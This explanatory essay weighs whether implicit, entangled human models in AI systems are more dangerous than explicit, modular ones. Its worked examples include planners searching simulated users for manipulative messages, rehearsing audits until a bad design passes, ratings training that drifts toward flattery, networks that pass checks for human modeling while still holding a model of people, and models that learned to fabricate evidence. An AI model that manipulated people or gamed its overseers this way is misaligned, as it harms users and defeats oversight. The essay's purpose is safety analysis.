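# Whether implicit, entangled models of people are more dangerous than explicit, modular ones

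## What a human model is, and what the words explicit and implicit combine

A human model is anything inside an AI system that lets the system predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Some human models are separate components that engineers designed, such as the record of a pupil's progress in a tutoring program. Others consist of knowledge that a neural network picked up during training and that is spread through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind is more dangerous. Some think the spread-out kind is worse because nobody can inspect it, restrict it or switch it off. Others think the designed component is worse because it makes accurate knowledge of people available to a program, which can use it to manipulate them by exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgment. Still others think the distinction matters less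 than the task a system performs and the results it is rewarded for.

The debate goes back to a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*, which urged caution about building advanced AI around models of human preferences at all. Some of the disagreement since then depends on what "explicit" and "implicit" mean, and the reason is easiest to see in ordinary software.

### Three everyday cases

Tutoring programs have used human models since at least the 1990s. In a technique called knowledge tracing, the program estimates what a pupil knows from past answers, usually to predict whether the next answer will be right. *DIKT* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that gives each skill a score between 0 and 1, converts the scores into a chance of success on each skill an exercise needs, and multiplies those chances. Suppose an exercise needs fractions and unit conversion, and the program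 puts a pupil's chances at 0.9 and 0.5. The predicted chance of a right answer is then 0.45, and a teacher can see that unit conversion is the weaker skill. If the teacher raises the pupil's score for unit conversion until the chance of success on that skill reaches 0.8, the prediction rises to 0.72. The paper notes that most neural systems for knowledge tracing store the pupil's state as a long list of numbers that don't correspond to particular skills.

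Recommender systems use opaque lists of this kind. *SocRipple* (2025) uses a simple form for video recommendation, in which a network turns each user's history into a vector (a list of numbers) and each video into another. The system multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to score how likely the user is to engage with the video. YouTube runs a much larger, related system, which Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *TokenMinds*. They trained a network on viewing histories and search queries to predict what each user will watch over the next 24 hours, and its output has fed recommendations on all of YouTube's traffic for more than nine months.

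Chatbots are the third case. A chatbot asked what color a football is may infer from the spelling that the writer is American and answer "brown". If the question says "colour", it may infer that the writer means the black and white ball. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define implicit personalization, in which a system infers a person's background from how they phrase a question and tailors the answer to that background. In a talk, Viegas (2024) showed ChatGPT switching to feminine adjectives for a user in a Portuguese conversation after the user mentioned wearing a dress.

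All three are user models, meaning human models of the particular person a system is dealing with. A network's general knowledge of what frightens or flatters people is a human model but not a user model. In the late 1980s, computational linguists commonly required a user model to have explicit contents that the system could separate from the rest of its knowledge. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) applied the term to whatever a chatbot's network holds about its user, which may be neither explicit nor separable. The term now covers both explicit, modular models and implicit, entangled ones.

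### One assistant, built twice

Suppose a company wants an assistant that advises students on how to study. A student, Ana, writes that she has reread chapter 4 three times, still feels lost, and has an exam on Friday.

In the first version, the planner build, a user-state component stores a short record of Ana: her mastery of chapter 4 is 0.3, her stress is high, and she tends to drop any task longer than half an hour. A separate component, the planner, compares possible actions by their predicted results. It drafts two replies and queries the user-state component about each. For an hour of practice problems, the user-state component returns a 30 percent chance that Ana does them and a gain of 8 exam points if she does, for an expected gain of 2.4 points. For a ten-minute worked example, it returns an 80 percent chance and a gain of 4 points, for an expected gain of 3.2 points. The assistant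 therefore sends the worked example.

The closest published work is SLOW (Wei, Li and Jiang, 2026), a tutoring system built to separate diagnosing a learner from choosing what to tell them. It grades each piece of knowledge on four levels from "unknown" to "learned", generates several candidate replies, and predicts the learner's emotional state after each one before choosing. Wei and colleagues criticize ordinary chatbot tutors for combining diagnosis and decision in a single pass, and call the result "entangled".

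In the second version, the ratings build, a single neural network takes Ana's message as input and produces the reply. Students give each reply one to five stars, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rated replies become more likely. Nobody defines a variable for mastery or stress. But panicking students rate a long revision plan differently from calm students, so weights that separate the two groups get more stars, and training favors them. After enough rounds, the network contains a human model that no engineer specified, which distinguishes panic from calm and changes the advice accordingly.

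Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, trained tutors in nearly this way, but rewarded them for a measured learning gain instead of stars. The tutor network receives only the dialogue, not the student's knowledge or misconceptions. The reward did not specify any teaching technique, yet the largest trained network more than doubled how often it pressed students to justify their answers. The student in training was a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, so the network learned what works on that student, which may not fully carry over to people.

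### Four properties under two pairs of words

An explicit human model is one that designers built on purpose, with inputs and outputs they can name. An implicit human model is knowledge of people that a system acquired in training without anyone building a component for it. A human model is modular if it sits in a part that engineers can remove or alter with little effect on the rest of the system. It is entangled if it shares parameters or activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) with other abilities, so that changing the model also changes those abilities, and vice versa.

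The labels "explicit and modular" and "implicit and entangled" combine four properties that can vary separately, so many real systems fit them poorly, although the planner build and the ratings build fit them well. A human model may be readable, meaning that a person can look at its contents and understand them. It may be removable. It may be queryable, meaning that a planner can use it to predict what a person would do in response to a given action. And it may be known, meaning that the designers are aware it exists.

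| Human model | Readable | Removable | Queryable | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-state component in the planner build | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of students in the ratings build | No | No | Only by asking in words | Not necessarily |
| Recommender's user vector | No | Mostly | Yes, one item at a time | Yes |
| Separate neural simulator of users | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary chatbot told to play a user | No | No | Yes | Yes |

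Neural simulators of users are a mixed case, because they are explicit and modular by the definitions above but their contents are about as opaque as a chatbot's. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 9 billion parameters to write what a human user would write next, including awkward behavior such as leaving criteria unstated, changing them partway through, and refusing to clarify. They then froze it and trained another AI system through conversations with it. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced a similar simulator, trained on the user's side of a large collection of chatbot conversations. Engineers made these simulators on purpose, each is stored in its own file, and anyone can query one by sending it a message. Phan and colleagues' simulator also writes out private reasoning before each message, which it learned from the reasons real users reported for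 their own messages. But this reasoning is also an output, so it may not describe the computation that produced the message.

The finished assistant runs without the simulator, but whatever it learned from conversations with evasive simulated users remains in its weights. This is a form of leakage, which means that information about people spreads outside the component meant to hold it.

User vectors have a milder version of the same problem. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how separately trained networks at Meta produce vectors for each user and pass them to the rankers, the networks that order what a person sees. Engineers can delete such a vector quickly, but the rankers also receive other facts about the user, so deleting it removes only part of their information about that person.

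The last row of the table is the most relevant to the safety debate. Developers without a purpose-built simulator commonly instruct an ordinary chatbot to play the user. With that one line of instruction, a planner could query an implicit, entangled human model much as it would query a designed component, even though the model's knowledge of people is spread through its weights. In the ratings build, the company could likewise ask the network how Ana would react to a given reply, though the answer may not draw on the same knowledge that shapes the network's advice.

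Designers can also learn that a human model exists without being able to find it. Jin and colleagues wanted to test whether a chatbot's inference about its user's background changes its answers. The direct test would change the inferred background and compare the answers, but nobody could say where in the network the inference was. So the researchers rewrote each question in the style of a different kind of writer, kept the meaning fixed, and checked statistically whether the paired answers differed. A positive result shows that the chatbot has a human model, but designers still can't read it.

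### Why predicting text means predicting people

In practice, the ratings build would start from a language model, which contains human models before anyone collects a rating. Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far. People aren't part of that definition, but they wrote the training text, and what they wrote next depended on what they believed and wanted.

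Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave the argument its simplest demonstration. Imagine an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one list of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything on both. Each article is ten statements by a single author, unsigned. A network that learns to predict the next statement is computing, in effect,

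P(next statement | statements so far) = Σ P(next statement | author type) × P(author type | statements so far),

with the sum running over the three types. The last factor is an inference about a person. It pays, as a small calculation shows. Assume the lists are equally long and do not overlap, authors of each type are equally common, and each author draws statements at random. After four statements from list A, a B-type author is impossible and an O-type author had only a 1 in 16 chance of producing that run, so the probability of an A-type author is 16/17. The next statement then comes from list A with probability 33/34, about 97 percent. A predictor that ignored authorship would say 50 percent.

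Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote what. A linear classifier recovered the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time. The network therefore represented the author type internally, and that representation affected its output.

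The encyclopedia is a toy example, and Andreas claims only that real language models sometimes form partial representations of what authors believe and intend. Andreas also describes an earlier experiment with real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, matching the ratings 92 percent of the time. Forcing that unit to an extreme value made the network write praise or complaints.

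Continuing a story requires more than continuing a review. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a passage in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that David has long wanted it himself. Continuing it sensibly requires keeping track of what Linda does not know and what David would rather hide. This is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, including when their beliefs are false. The paper compares the trained network to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters. Later training turns such a network into an assistant and, according to the paper, mostly refines one of those characters.

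If the designers of the planner build use a language model to draft the replies, the assistant contains both Ana's tidy record and everything the language model learned about anxious students. SLOW has the same mix, since its separate stages run on general-purpose language models.

### Probes, steering and ablation

Researchers have three main tools for studying a human model that nobody designed. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's internal activations, as in Andreas's test for author type. A high score shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a high score may not even show that the network computed anything, because the input text alone sometimes reveals the fact. Garg proposes first measuring how well simple features of the input predict the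 fact, then crediting the network only with the improvement over that baseline.

Steering means adding a vector to a network's activations to change what it represents as true or how it behaves. If steering in the "panicking student" direction makes the ratings build respond more soothingly, that direction has a causal role, which is stronger evidence than a probe can give. Probes and steering are often used together. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dashboard where probes show people a chatbot's estimate of their age or education and steering lets them change it.

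Ablation switches off or overwrites part of a network to see what that part was needed for. Zheng and colleagues use a simple version at Meta, replacing a user vector with zeros and measuring how much the predictions worsen. The engineers know where to put the zeros because the vector is separate. In the ratings build, they would first have to find the part that responds to panic, and switching it off might also damage the network's ability to recognize that an exam is close.

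### What "dangerous" covers

Calling one kind of human model more dangerous than another can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

One factor is how well the model predicts people, since poor predictions are a poor basis for manipulation. Neither explicit nor implicit models are more accurate by definition. Wu and colleagues' system, which produces readable skill scores, predicted better than the rival systems they tested on three datasets, so a readable model need not be less accurate. But a readable record can still be wrong. *Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutoring agent that keeps an explicit profile of each learner's mastery, misconceptions and preferences. In one case the agent wrote a sound handout on conditional probability, then triggered an update to the student's profile even though the student had submitted no work.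 Of the 169 trials in which the teaching material was good, 77 failed because of errors like this, skipped steps or other side effects.

Implicit models also mispredict people. Phan and colleagues report that the same agent completed its tasks with 63.6 percent of real users but with 82 to 84 percent of users played by leading chatbots, presumably because chatbots are unusually cooperative customers. It is less clear whether an explicit student model makes a tutor more effective. In *BEAGLE* (2026), a tutor with no explicit model of the student's knowledge got simulated students to a solution in five of ten runs, and one that used mastery estimates did so in four, a difference too small to show which tutor is more effective.

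Danger also depends on how easily someone, or the training process itself, can turn the model against the people it describes. In the planner build, this could take a single edit. If someone replaced "exam points" with "months of paid subscription" as the quantity to maximize, the component would return predictions about Ana for the new purpose just as it did for the old one. The ratings build has no such line to edit, so changing its purpose would ordinarily require new training or at least new instructions. But its original purpose may already be slightly wrong. Stars measure what students like to hear, and training on them could push the network toward flattery without anyone intending it.

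Finally, there is the chance that somebody notices and stops it. The planner build can log every query, so an auditor who finds repeated queries about how Ana would respond to being frightened has evidence to act on and can disconnect the component the same day. With the ratings build, the auditor can examine the replies and perhaps use some probes, then either retrain the network or withdraw it. It is also possible to notice a problem without being able to stop it, or to stop it without noticing it. Engineers at a recommender company can zero out a user vector without understanding what was in it, while Jin and colleagues' paired questions can expose an inference about the user that no one knows how to remove.

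## The case that implicit models are more dangerous

The case against implicit human models starts from the difference between auditing the planner build and auditing the ratings build. Its strongest form has six premises.

1. Engineers can inspect, ablate or restrict a human model only if they can point to it, which means saying what part of the system holds it and what goes in and out.
2. They can point to an explicit, modular human model because they built it. They cannot reliably point to an implicit, entangled one.
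3. Inspecting, ablating and restricting a human model prevents much of the manipulation that the model would otherwise make possible.
4. An ability to predict people is worse if nobody has noticed it, because nobody tests or limits it, and implicit models are more likely to go unnoticed.
5. A system with an explicit human model does not also contain an equally good implicit one.
6. Implicit human models predict people about as well as explicit ones and are about as easy to use for manipulation.

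If all six premises hold, then of two systems that do the same job, the one with the implicit model is more dangerous. This argument is a reconstruction, and much of its material comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Scott Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar, and from Garrabrant's later arguments. Both sources oppose human models in general, and neither ranks implicit ones as worse than explicit ones. The last two premises are additions needed for the conclusion to follow.

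### What inspection, ablation and restriction require

To inspect a system's model of a person, an auditor needs to know where it is, be able to translate it into terms people understand, and have some assurance that the rest of the system doesn't hold a second copy. In the planner build, the auditor can open Ana's record, see a mastery score of 0.3 for chapter 4, and compare it with her quiz answers. An auditor can't read a neural simulator of users this way, but can still learn a lot by querying it.

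Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used a separate user model in this way in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can gain by shifting its users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a network on records of what users saw and chose, and structured it to output an estimate of each user's preferences. They used it to simulate how those preferences would change under a recommender not yet deployed, and compared the result with how they would change if users saw random content. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35 percent worse than one that served only current tastes, which in turn scored 40 percent worse than one trained with a penalty for straying too far from the random-content baseline. The result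 supports the premise that having a model of people that engineers can identify helps prevent manipulation, though the experiment used simulated users.

Ablating part of a system requires a clear boundary around that part, a neutral value to replace it, and evidence that the system can't infer the missing information from something else. Engineers can delete "stress: high" from Ana's record, but a planner that still reads her message can infer her stress from it. In an entangled network, the ablation may also damage other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a method removes an attribute from a network's activations completely and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that the attribute is statistically independent of the content worth keeping. When the two are correlated, the paper notes, it may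 be impossible to remove the attribute completely and preserve all of that content. Panic and an upcoming exam are correlated, so completely erasing panic from the ratings build would also erase some of the network's information about exam dates.

Restriction means limiting which queries about people the planner can send to the user-state component, and logging those it sends. The component might return an estimate of how likely Ana is to finish a task, but not of how frightened a draft message would make her. The number of queries also needs a limit. A planner that can test ten thousand drafts may select frightening ones because they get the most work out of Ana, without ever sending a query about fear, though the log would show the search. Restriction works only if the planner has no other source of information about Ana.

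Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a stricter limit, which changes how the planner scores its options. They call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's preferences are their main example. The planner scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part stayed as it would have been under some default action:

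score(a) = expected reward under action a, with the delicate state set to its value under the default action.

Suppose the planner considers a third reply, which tells Ana that she is about to fail. The planner predicts that this reply will gain her 5 exam points, 4 from fear and 1 from what it tells her about the exam. Under ordinary scoring, the reply beats the worked example, which has an expected gain of 3.2. If the planner instead holds Ana's fear at the level a neutral reply would produce, the frightening reply scores 1. The worked example doesn't depend on fear, so it still scores 3.2, and the planner chooses it.

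A program can hold Ana's fear fixed only if someone has given it a variable for fear. Farquhar and colleagues assume that designers can separate the delicate part of the situation from the rest. They also note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so the calculation has to run inside a causal model. The planner may still frighten Ana as a side effect, even though its objective no longer rewards her fear. In the ratings build, a five-star rating combines the effects of fear, flattery and good advice in one number. To separate them, the company would have to build an explicit model of students.

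### Abilities that nobody has noticed

A company that doesn't know its assistant can tell panic from calm has no reason to test how it treats panicking students or to keep it out of some settings. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that relatively simple classifiers can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. It suggests that chatbots may hold knowledge about their users that the users can't see, and may even deny having it. The suggestion about chatbots is conjecture, but smaller networks do acquire such knowledge without being trained to. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to guess whether a tweet had mentioned another user, using data balanced so that this task gave no clue to the writer's race or gender. A classifier given the networks' activations could still guess race correctly 71.5 percent of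 the time and gender 60.1 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The premise is strongest for harm that nobody intends. It may even be backwards for deliberate misuse, since a person can't exploit an ability without knowing it exists. It also applies more to particular abilities than to human modeling in general. Developers have good reason to expect that any chatbot models people, because people wrote its training text, but they may not know that their assistant has learned which students will accept flattery in place of help.

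### Garrabrant's oversight argument

*Thoughts on Human Models* gives as its first reason for caution that modeling people can make audits less reliable. In its example, an AI system designs a city's transit network and people judge the result. A system that models people may learn what looks good to the judges, which can differ from what is good. Suppose half of the designs are good and judges approve 90 percent of those. If the system knows nothing about the judges and they approve 20 percent of the bad designs, the probability that an approved design is good is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 percent. If the system has learned to make bad designs persuasive, so that judges approve 80 percent of them, that probability drops to 0.45/0.85, or about 53 percent.

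In a 2021 conversation with DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, Garrabrant said the post had left out the strongest reason, which concerns the system's internal reasoning. In this view, modeling people is "close" to manipulating them because overseers can't tell the two apart, whether or not a system is likely to slip from one into the other.

Garrabrant thought that perhaps 20 years of hard work would let overseers tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people. He saw no hope of telling whether its thinking about people was legitimate or manipulative. There is no sharp line between good communication and manipulation, and both draw on the same knowledge. An assistant working out how to calm Ana so that she can study would do nearly the same thinking as one working out how to calm her so that she keeps her subscription.

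However, overseers only need a boundary that keeps out the bad behavior and allows enough good behavior to be useful, such as designing better transistors or quantum computers. Garrabrant therefore proposed excluding all human modeling, even the harmless kind, because overseers might be able to tell whether a system had crossed that line. Garrabrant thought this direction was worth exploring but had no detailed plan. Shah was more hopeful about oversight and preferred to put the effort into that.

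### From every human model to implicit ones

Garrabrant's line rules out Ana's tidy record as firmly as the diffuse knowledge in the ratings build. *Thoughts on Human Models* has a passage on implicit human models, but treats them as an obstacle to avoiding human models altogether. It notes that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who set it.

Neither Garrabrant nor the post argues from this to a preference for explicit models. That would require further premises, including that some systems have to predict people. An assistant that advises students can't do its job without predicting them, so its designers can choose only what kind of human model it has.

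One could also claim that a separate component makes manipulation easier to recognize. With the planner build, overseers can read which queries the planner made about Ana and which quantity it was maximizing, instead of having to interpret a stream of thought. That helps them somewhat to draw the distinction Garrabrant considered hopeless, although innocent-looking queries can still serve a bad purpose.

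The hardest step is keeping knowledge of people out of everything except the component. If designers manage that, Garrabrant's line becomes useful inside the system. Overseers would check that the planner does no thinking about people, which is the easier of the two tests. All such thinking would happen where they can log it. A planner that runs on an ordinary language model fails this test from the start.

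### Checking for shared information

Garrabrant also had a rough idea of how overseers might check for human modeling, which was to ask whether a system's internals share information with what people do. The standard measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. If half of all students are panicking, a student's state carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If a classifier reading the ratings build's activations is right 90 percent of the time for both groups, about 0.47 bits remain, so the activations share at least 0.53 bits with the student's state.

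Donald Hobson, an audience member, objected that mutual information is too weak a test. A system that schedules trains learns that platforms fill up at eight in the morning, which is information about people but hardly a model of their minds. Hobson suggested counting only the information that remains once physics and other background facts are known. Garrabrant agreed that plain mutual information was the wrong test and said that the right concept, perhaps a "logical mutual information", did not exist yet. Mutual information also requires a probability distribution, so somebody has to decide which people and situations the check covers.

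Two lines of work supply parts of what is missing, though neither was meant to answer Garrabrant. *Conditional probing* (2021) resembles Hobson's suggestion. Like Garg's proposal for probes, it measures only what a network's activations add to a baseline. If the exam date alone predicts panic correctly 70 percent of the time, and adding the activations raises this to 90 percent, the activations add 20 percentage points.

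The other gap concerns who can use the information. An encrypted message may contain everything in the original and still be useless to a reader who can't break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Under this definition, decrypting a message creates usable information, whereas under the classical definition processing can never add information. An overseer's simple probe may therefore find nothing about Ana in activations that the rest of the network can use.

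Large amounts of shared information are also hard to measure. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) studied lower bounds that are almost certainly correct whatever the data's distribution. They proved that with N samples, such a bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A million samples can therefore certify at most about 47 bits. That would be plenty for an alarm that only detects whether information is shared. But if nearly every useful system shares a little information with people, overseers need to tell a little from a lot, and these bounds can't certify the larger amounts. McAllester and Stratos point out that estimates without a guarantee can still be useful.

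Using the check during training creates another problem. Garrabrant compared the idea to preventing a credit-scoring network from using race by training it against an adversary, a second network that tries to detect race in the first one's final layer. Elazar and Goldberg had tested this approach on tweets. In one run the adversary fell to 49 percent accuracy, no better than chance. Yet a new classifier with the same design, trained afterward on the finished network's activations, predicted race correctly 56 percent of the time. Across their four main tests the new classifiers scored between 56 and 63 percent, a modest leak that the adversary had not detected. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) that many later removal methods have the same weakness. So a network that has learned to pass a check for human modeling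 may still contain a human model.

### Premises that evidence could overturn

One premise of this case is that engineers must locate a model of people before they can restrict it. That premise would weaken if they could reliably train an entangled system not to manipulate people without knowing where it stores information about them. Another premise is that nobody can reliably locate an implicit model. That would be false if probes recovered what a large network infers about its user and steering confirmed that the network relies on those inferences. Routine testing before release might also reveal most unnoticed abilities.

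The argument assumes that a system with an explicit model of people will not also have an equally good implicit one. Whether this is true depends on training. If a planner learns about students anyway while it works with the user-state component, the company has two models of them and can restrict only one. The argument also assumes that implicit models are about as accurate and as easy to exploit as explicit ones. If they are much weaker, their opacity could matter less than the power a good explicit model gives to whoever controls the planner.

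## The case that explicit models are more dangerous

The boundary around the user-state component in the planner build lets an auditor inspect the component, but it also makes the component easy for the planner to use. The planner can submit a draft message, get a prediction of what Ana would do, and then try another draft. Nothing in this loop depends on whether the message is good for Ana. The argument that explicit human models are more dangerous rests mainly on this loop.

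### Searching on a simulated person

So far the planner has compared two or three replies. It could compare thousands, because a simulated Ana doesn't complain or leave. Suppose drafts differ in how well they keep her subscribed, and their effects follow a bell curve. The best of 10 random drafts is then about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 better. If the simulator's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the real effects, the draft it ranks first has an expected advantage over an average draft of

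expected gain = ρ × σ × m(N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the effects and m(N) is 1.5 for 10 drafts and 3.2 for 1,000. A mediocre simulator with a ρ of 0.5, choosing among 1,000 drafts, gains 1.6 standard deviations. That is slightly more than a perfect simulator gains with 10 drafts, so a longer search can make up for a worse model of the person. The formula becomes too optimistic for very long searches, which also turn up drafts that exploit the simulator's mistakes and would do nothing to the real Ana.

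Developers can run the same kind of search during training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for persuading a simulated juror to convict, and the models came to fabricate evidence more than four times as often.

The ratings build learns only from replies that real students rated. Its network is a policy, a function that takes a situation and produces a response, and training provides no direct evidence about responses it never sent. Training leaves the network with responses that worked in particular kinds of situations. It may soothe a panicking student before an exam because soothing earned high ratings, without containing any prediction of how that student would react to a price increase. To pursue a new goal, the company would have to collect new feedback from students, some of whom would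 object.

This contrast is clearest for a network that learned from ratings alone. But if the build trained on ratings started as a language model, someone can tell it to play Ana and run the search on its answers. The loop therefore requires a human model that a planner can query, whether or not engineers built that model on purpose. Explicit models meet this condition by design, while implicit ones meet it only if the network's answers draw on the knowledge useful for manipulation.

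A queryable component also works for any goal the planner is given, including a thief's. A neural simulator of users is a file, so anyone who copies it can run searches on their own computers. The company's query logs, one of the main advantages of the planner build, would not record those searches.

### Audits that the planner can rehearse

*Thoughts on Human Models* opposes human models of both kinds, but several of its arguments support this case. One is that in an audit, the judges' approval of a transit design means less if the system has learned what looks good to them. The post compares such a system to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material, so that a higher score shows less about what the student knows.

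An explicit model of the judges amounts to an unlimited supply of past tests. In the earlier calculation, judges who faced a system that knew nothing about them approved 20 percent of bad designs by mistake. A planner with an accurate model of those judges can generate bad designs until it finds one that they would approve. If their mistakes on different designs are independent, the chance that at least one of N bad designs would pass is

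1 − 0.8^N,

which is 20 percent for one design, 89 percent for ten and almost 99 percent for twenty. The planner has no preference for bad designs as such. But if designers reward it for approval, it will submit whatever passes, and the post expects such a system to fool people to the extent that designs that only look good are easier to produce than good ones.

Designers create a weaker version of this pressure even without a human model. When auditors reject a design, the designers debug the system and try again, and each round gives a flawed design another chance to pass. The post calls this outer-loop optimization, in contrast to in-loop optimization, the search the system itself carries out. The post describes the outer loop as less worrying, partly because it runs less often. By the formula above, three rounds of audits on bad designs give a 49 percent chance that one passes, while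 a planner could rehearse the audit thousands of times overnight. The auditors would also see the designs they rejected and might become suspicious, but they would see the rehearsals only if they read the query logs.

A commenter on the post objected that no useful audit can be fully independent, because a system whose designs satisfy people must have some information about what people want. The system does need that information, but it doesn't need a detailed model of the judges' mistakes. Designers who built an explicit model also know whose judgments went into it, so they can keep a second panel of judges for the final audit. If the second panel's mistakes were independent of the first panel's, it would still reject 80 percent of the bad designs that fooled the first. In practice people often fall for the same tricks, so it would reject fewer.

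### What a bug can do with a model of people

The post's second argument is about implementation mistakes. Because of bugs and confusion, the first advanced system people build will probably differ slightly from the intended design, so similar programs need to be safe too. A faulty system with little information about people could still do great damage. But the post argues that the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people want, and that faulty behavior is more dangerous when it draws on that information.

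Its toy example is a sign error, which makes a system minimize what it should maximize. OpenAI researchers made this error while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. They used an explicit human model, a separate network that predicted people's ratings. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. But the change also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the output close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

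Because the system had an accurate model of what people disliked, an ordinary bug made it produce exactly that. The incident is weaker evidence that explicit models are worse than implicit ones, because the same bug in the ratings build would also make training favor replies that students hate. However, students would have to read and rate those replies before the network could learn from them, so somebody would probably notice. A stored model of the raters can supply feedback all night without anyone reading the output. In the planner build, a sign error would take effect without training, since the planner would start choosing the worst draft with the next message.

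The post describes two other ways a bug could be worse in a system that models people. A faulty system could use a good psychological model to hide its activity or to exploit what its overseers overlook. And if a system accurately represents people's values and acts to satisfy them, outsiders can gain by threatening what people value. A commenter replied that such threats only work against a system that shares people's values, and that such a system is still better than one that doesn't. Both risks depend on how much the system knows about people, but not clearly on where it stores that knowledge.

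### How close prediction is to manipulation

The post also claims that modeling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space", meaning that few changes would turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. A commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking and gave a counterexample. Taylor, a data scientist at a police department, sees detectives wasting time on crimes they never solve. Taylor wants to train a simple statistical model on past cases to predict which crimes police will solve. It would be strange to stop this project on the grounds that the model is too close to a system that attempts the perfect crime.

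The best reply is to compare how many changes each system would need. To turn Taylor's model into a criminal planner, someone would have to add a program that invents crimes and a way to carry them out. The predictions might also fail once they guided a criminal's choices, because the model has only learned correlations in past cases. The planner build already has the corresponding parts, so someone would only have to change the quantity it maximizes. The objection therefore defeats the claim about models of people in general, but not about a model connected to a planner that acts on those people.

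Garrabrant replied in the discussion that predicting people across a wide range of inputs is a very similar task to manipulating them. Judged by breadth, Taylor's model poses little danger, since it predicts a single fact about one kind of event. But breadth gives no special reason to fear explicit models, because a large chatbot predicts people across a far wider range of situations than Ana's user-state component does. A planner that can query the chatbot is about as close to manipulation as the planner build.

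### How many people a simulator replaces

A company without a simulator can still look for manipulative messages by trying them on people. The number of people this takes gives a rough measure of what the simulator adds. Suppose the company wants to know whether a message gets 6 percent of students to renew their subscriptions instead of 5 percent. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give a common rule of thumb for the number of people each message needs:

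n ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of the responses. The 16 comes from accepting a 5 percent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 percent chance of missing one that does. For a yes-or-no response, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the average response rate, here 5.5 percent. This gives

n ≈ 16 × 0.055 × 0.945 / 0.01² ≈ 8,300.

Testing 100 messages would therefore take about 830,000 people, while an accurate simulator would need no new people. People in a real test can also report it. If one in a hundred people who receive a frightening message complains, each such message produces about 83 complaints.

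The figure of 830,000 is somewhat low for a search among 100 messages. With 99 comparisons against a standard message, chance alone would produce about five apparent differences. A stricter threshold that corrects for this raises the total to about 1.9 million people. Dropping weak messages early would reduce it.

The lack of a simulator protects people less as a service grows. A tutoring company with 10,000 students can't test even two messages, because that takes 16,600 people, so a simulator would give it an ability it could not get by experiment. OpenAI, by contrast, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The 830,000 people needed to test 100 messages are about 0.07 percent of them, and even 1.9 million are less than 0.2 percent. A service of that size could finish the test within a week, and nearly all of its users would notice nothing.

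This applies to messages meant for large groups. A message tailored to Ana can only be tested on Ana, not on 8,300 people, and she would notice if the assistant tried 100 approaches. For tailored messages, a simulator keeps its advantage at any scale, provided it can predict individuals.

### How well current simulators predict people

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses a simulator's accuracy as an equivalent number of real respondents. Adding simulated answers reduces random noise but not the simulator's bias, so beyond some point a larger simulated sample only looks more precise. The researchers located that point by comparing simulated answers with real ones across hundreds of questions. On American opinion surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 real respondents, the most of the eight models they tested. On school mathematics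 questions, all eight were worth around 20 or fewer. A sample of 58 people measures a 5 percent response rate with a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so it can't distinguish 5 percent from 6.

Those models are now old, and a planner may not need such accurate estimates. It only has to rank two messages by how well they work, and an error that shifts both predictions equally doesn't change the ranking.

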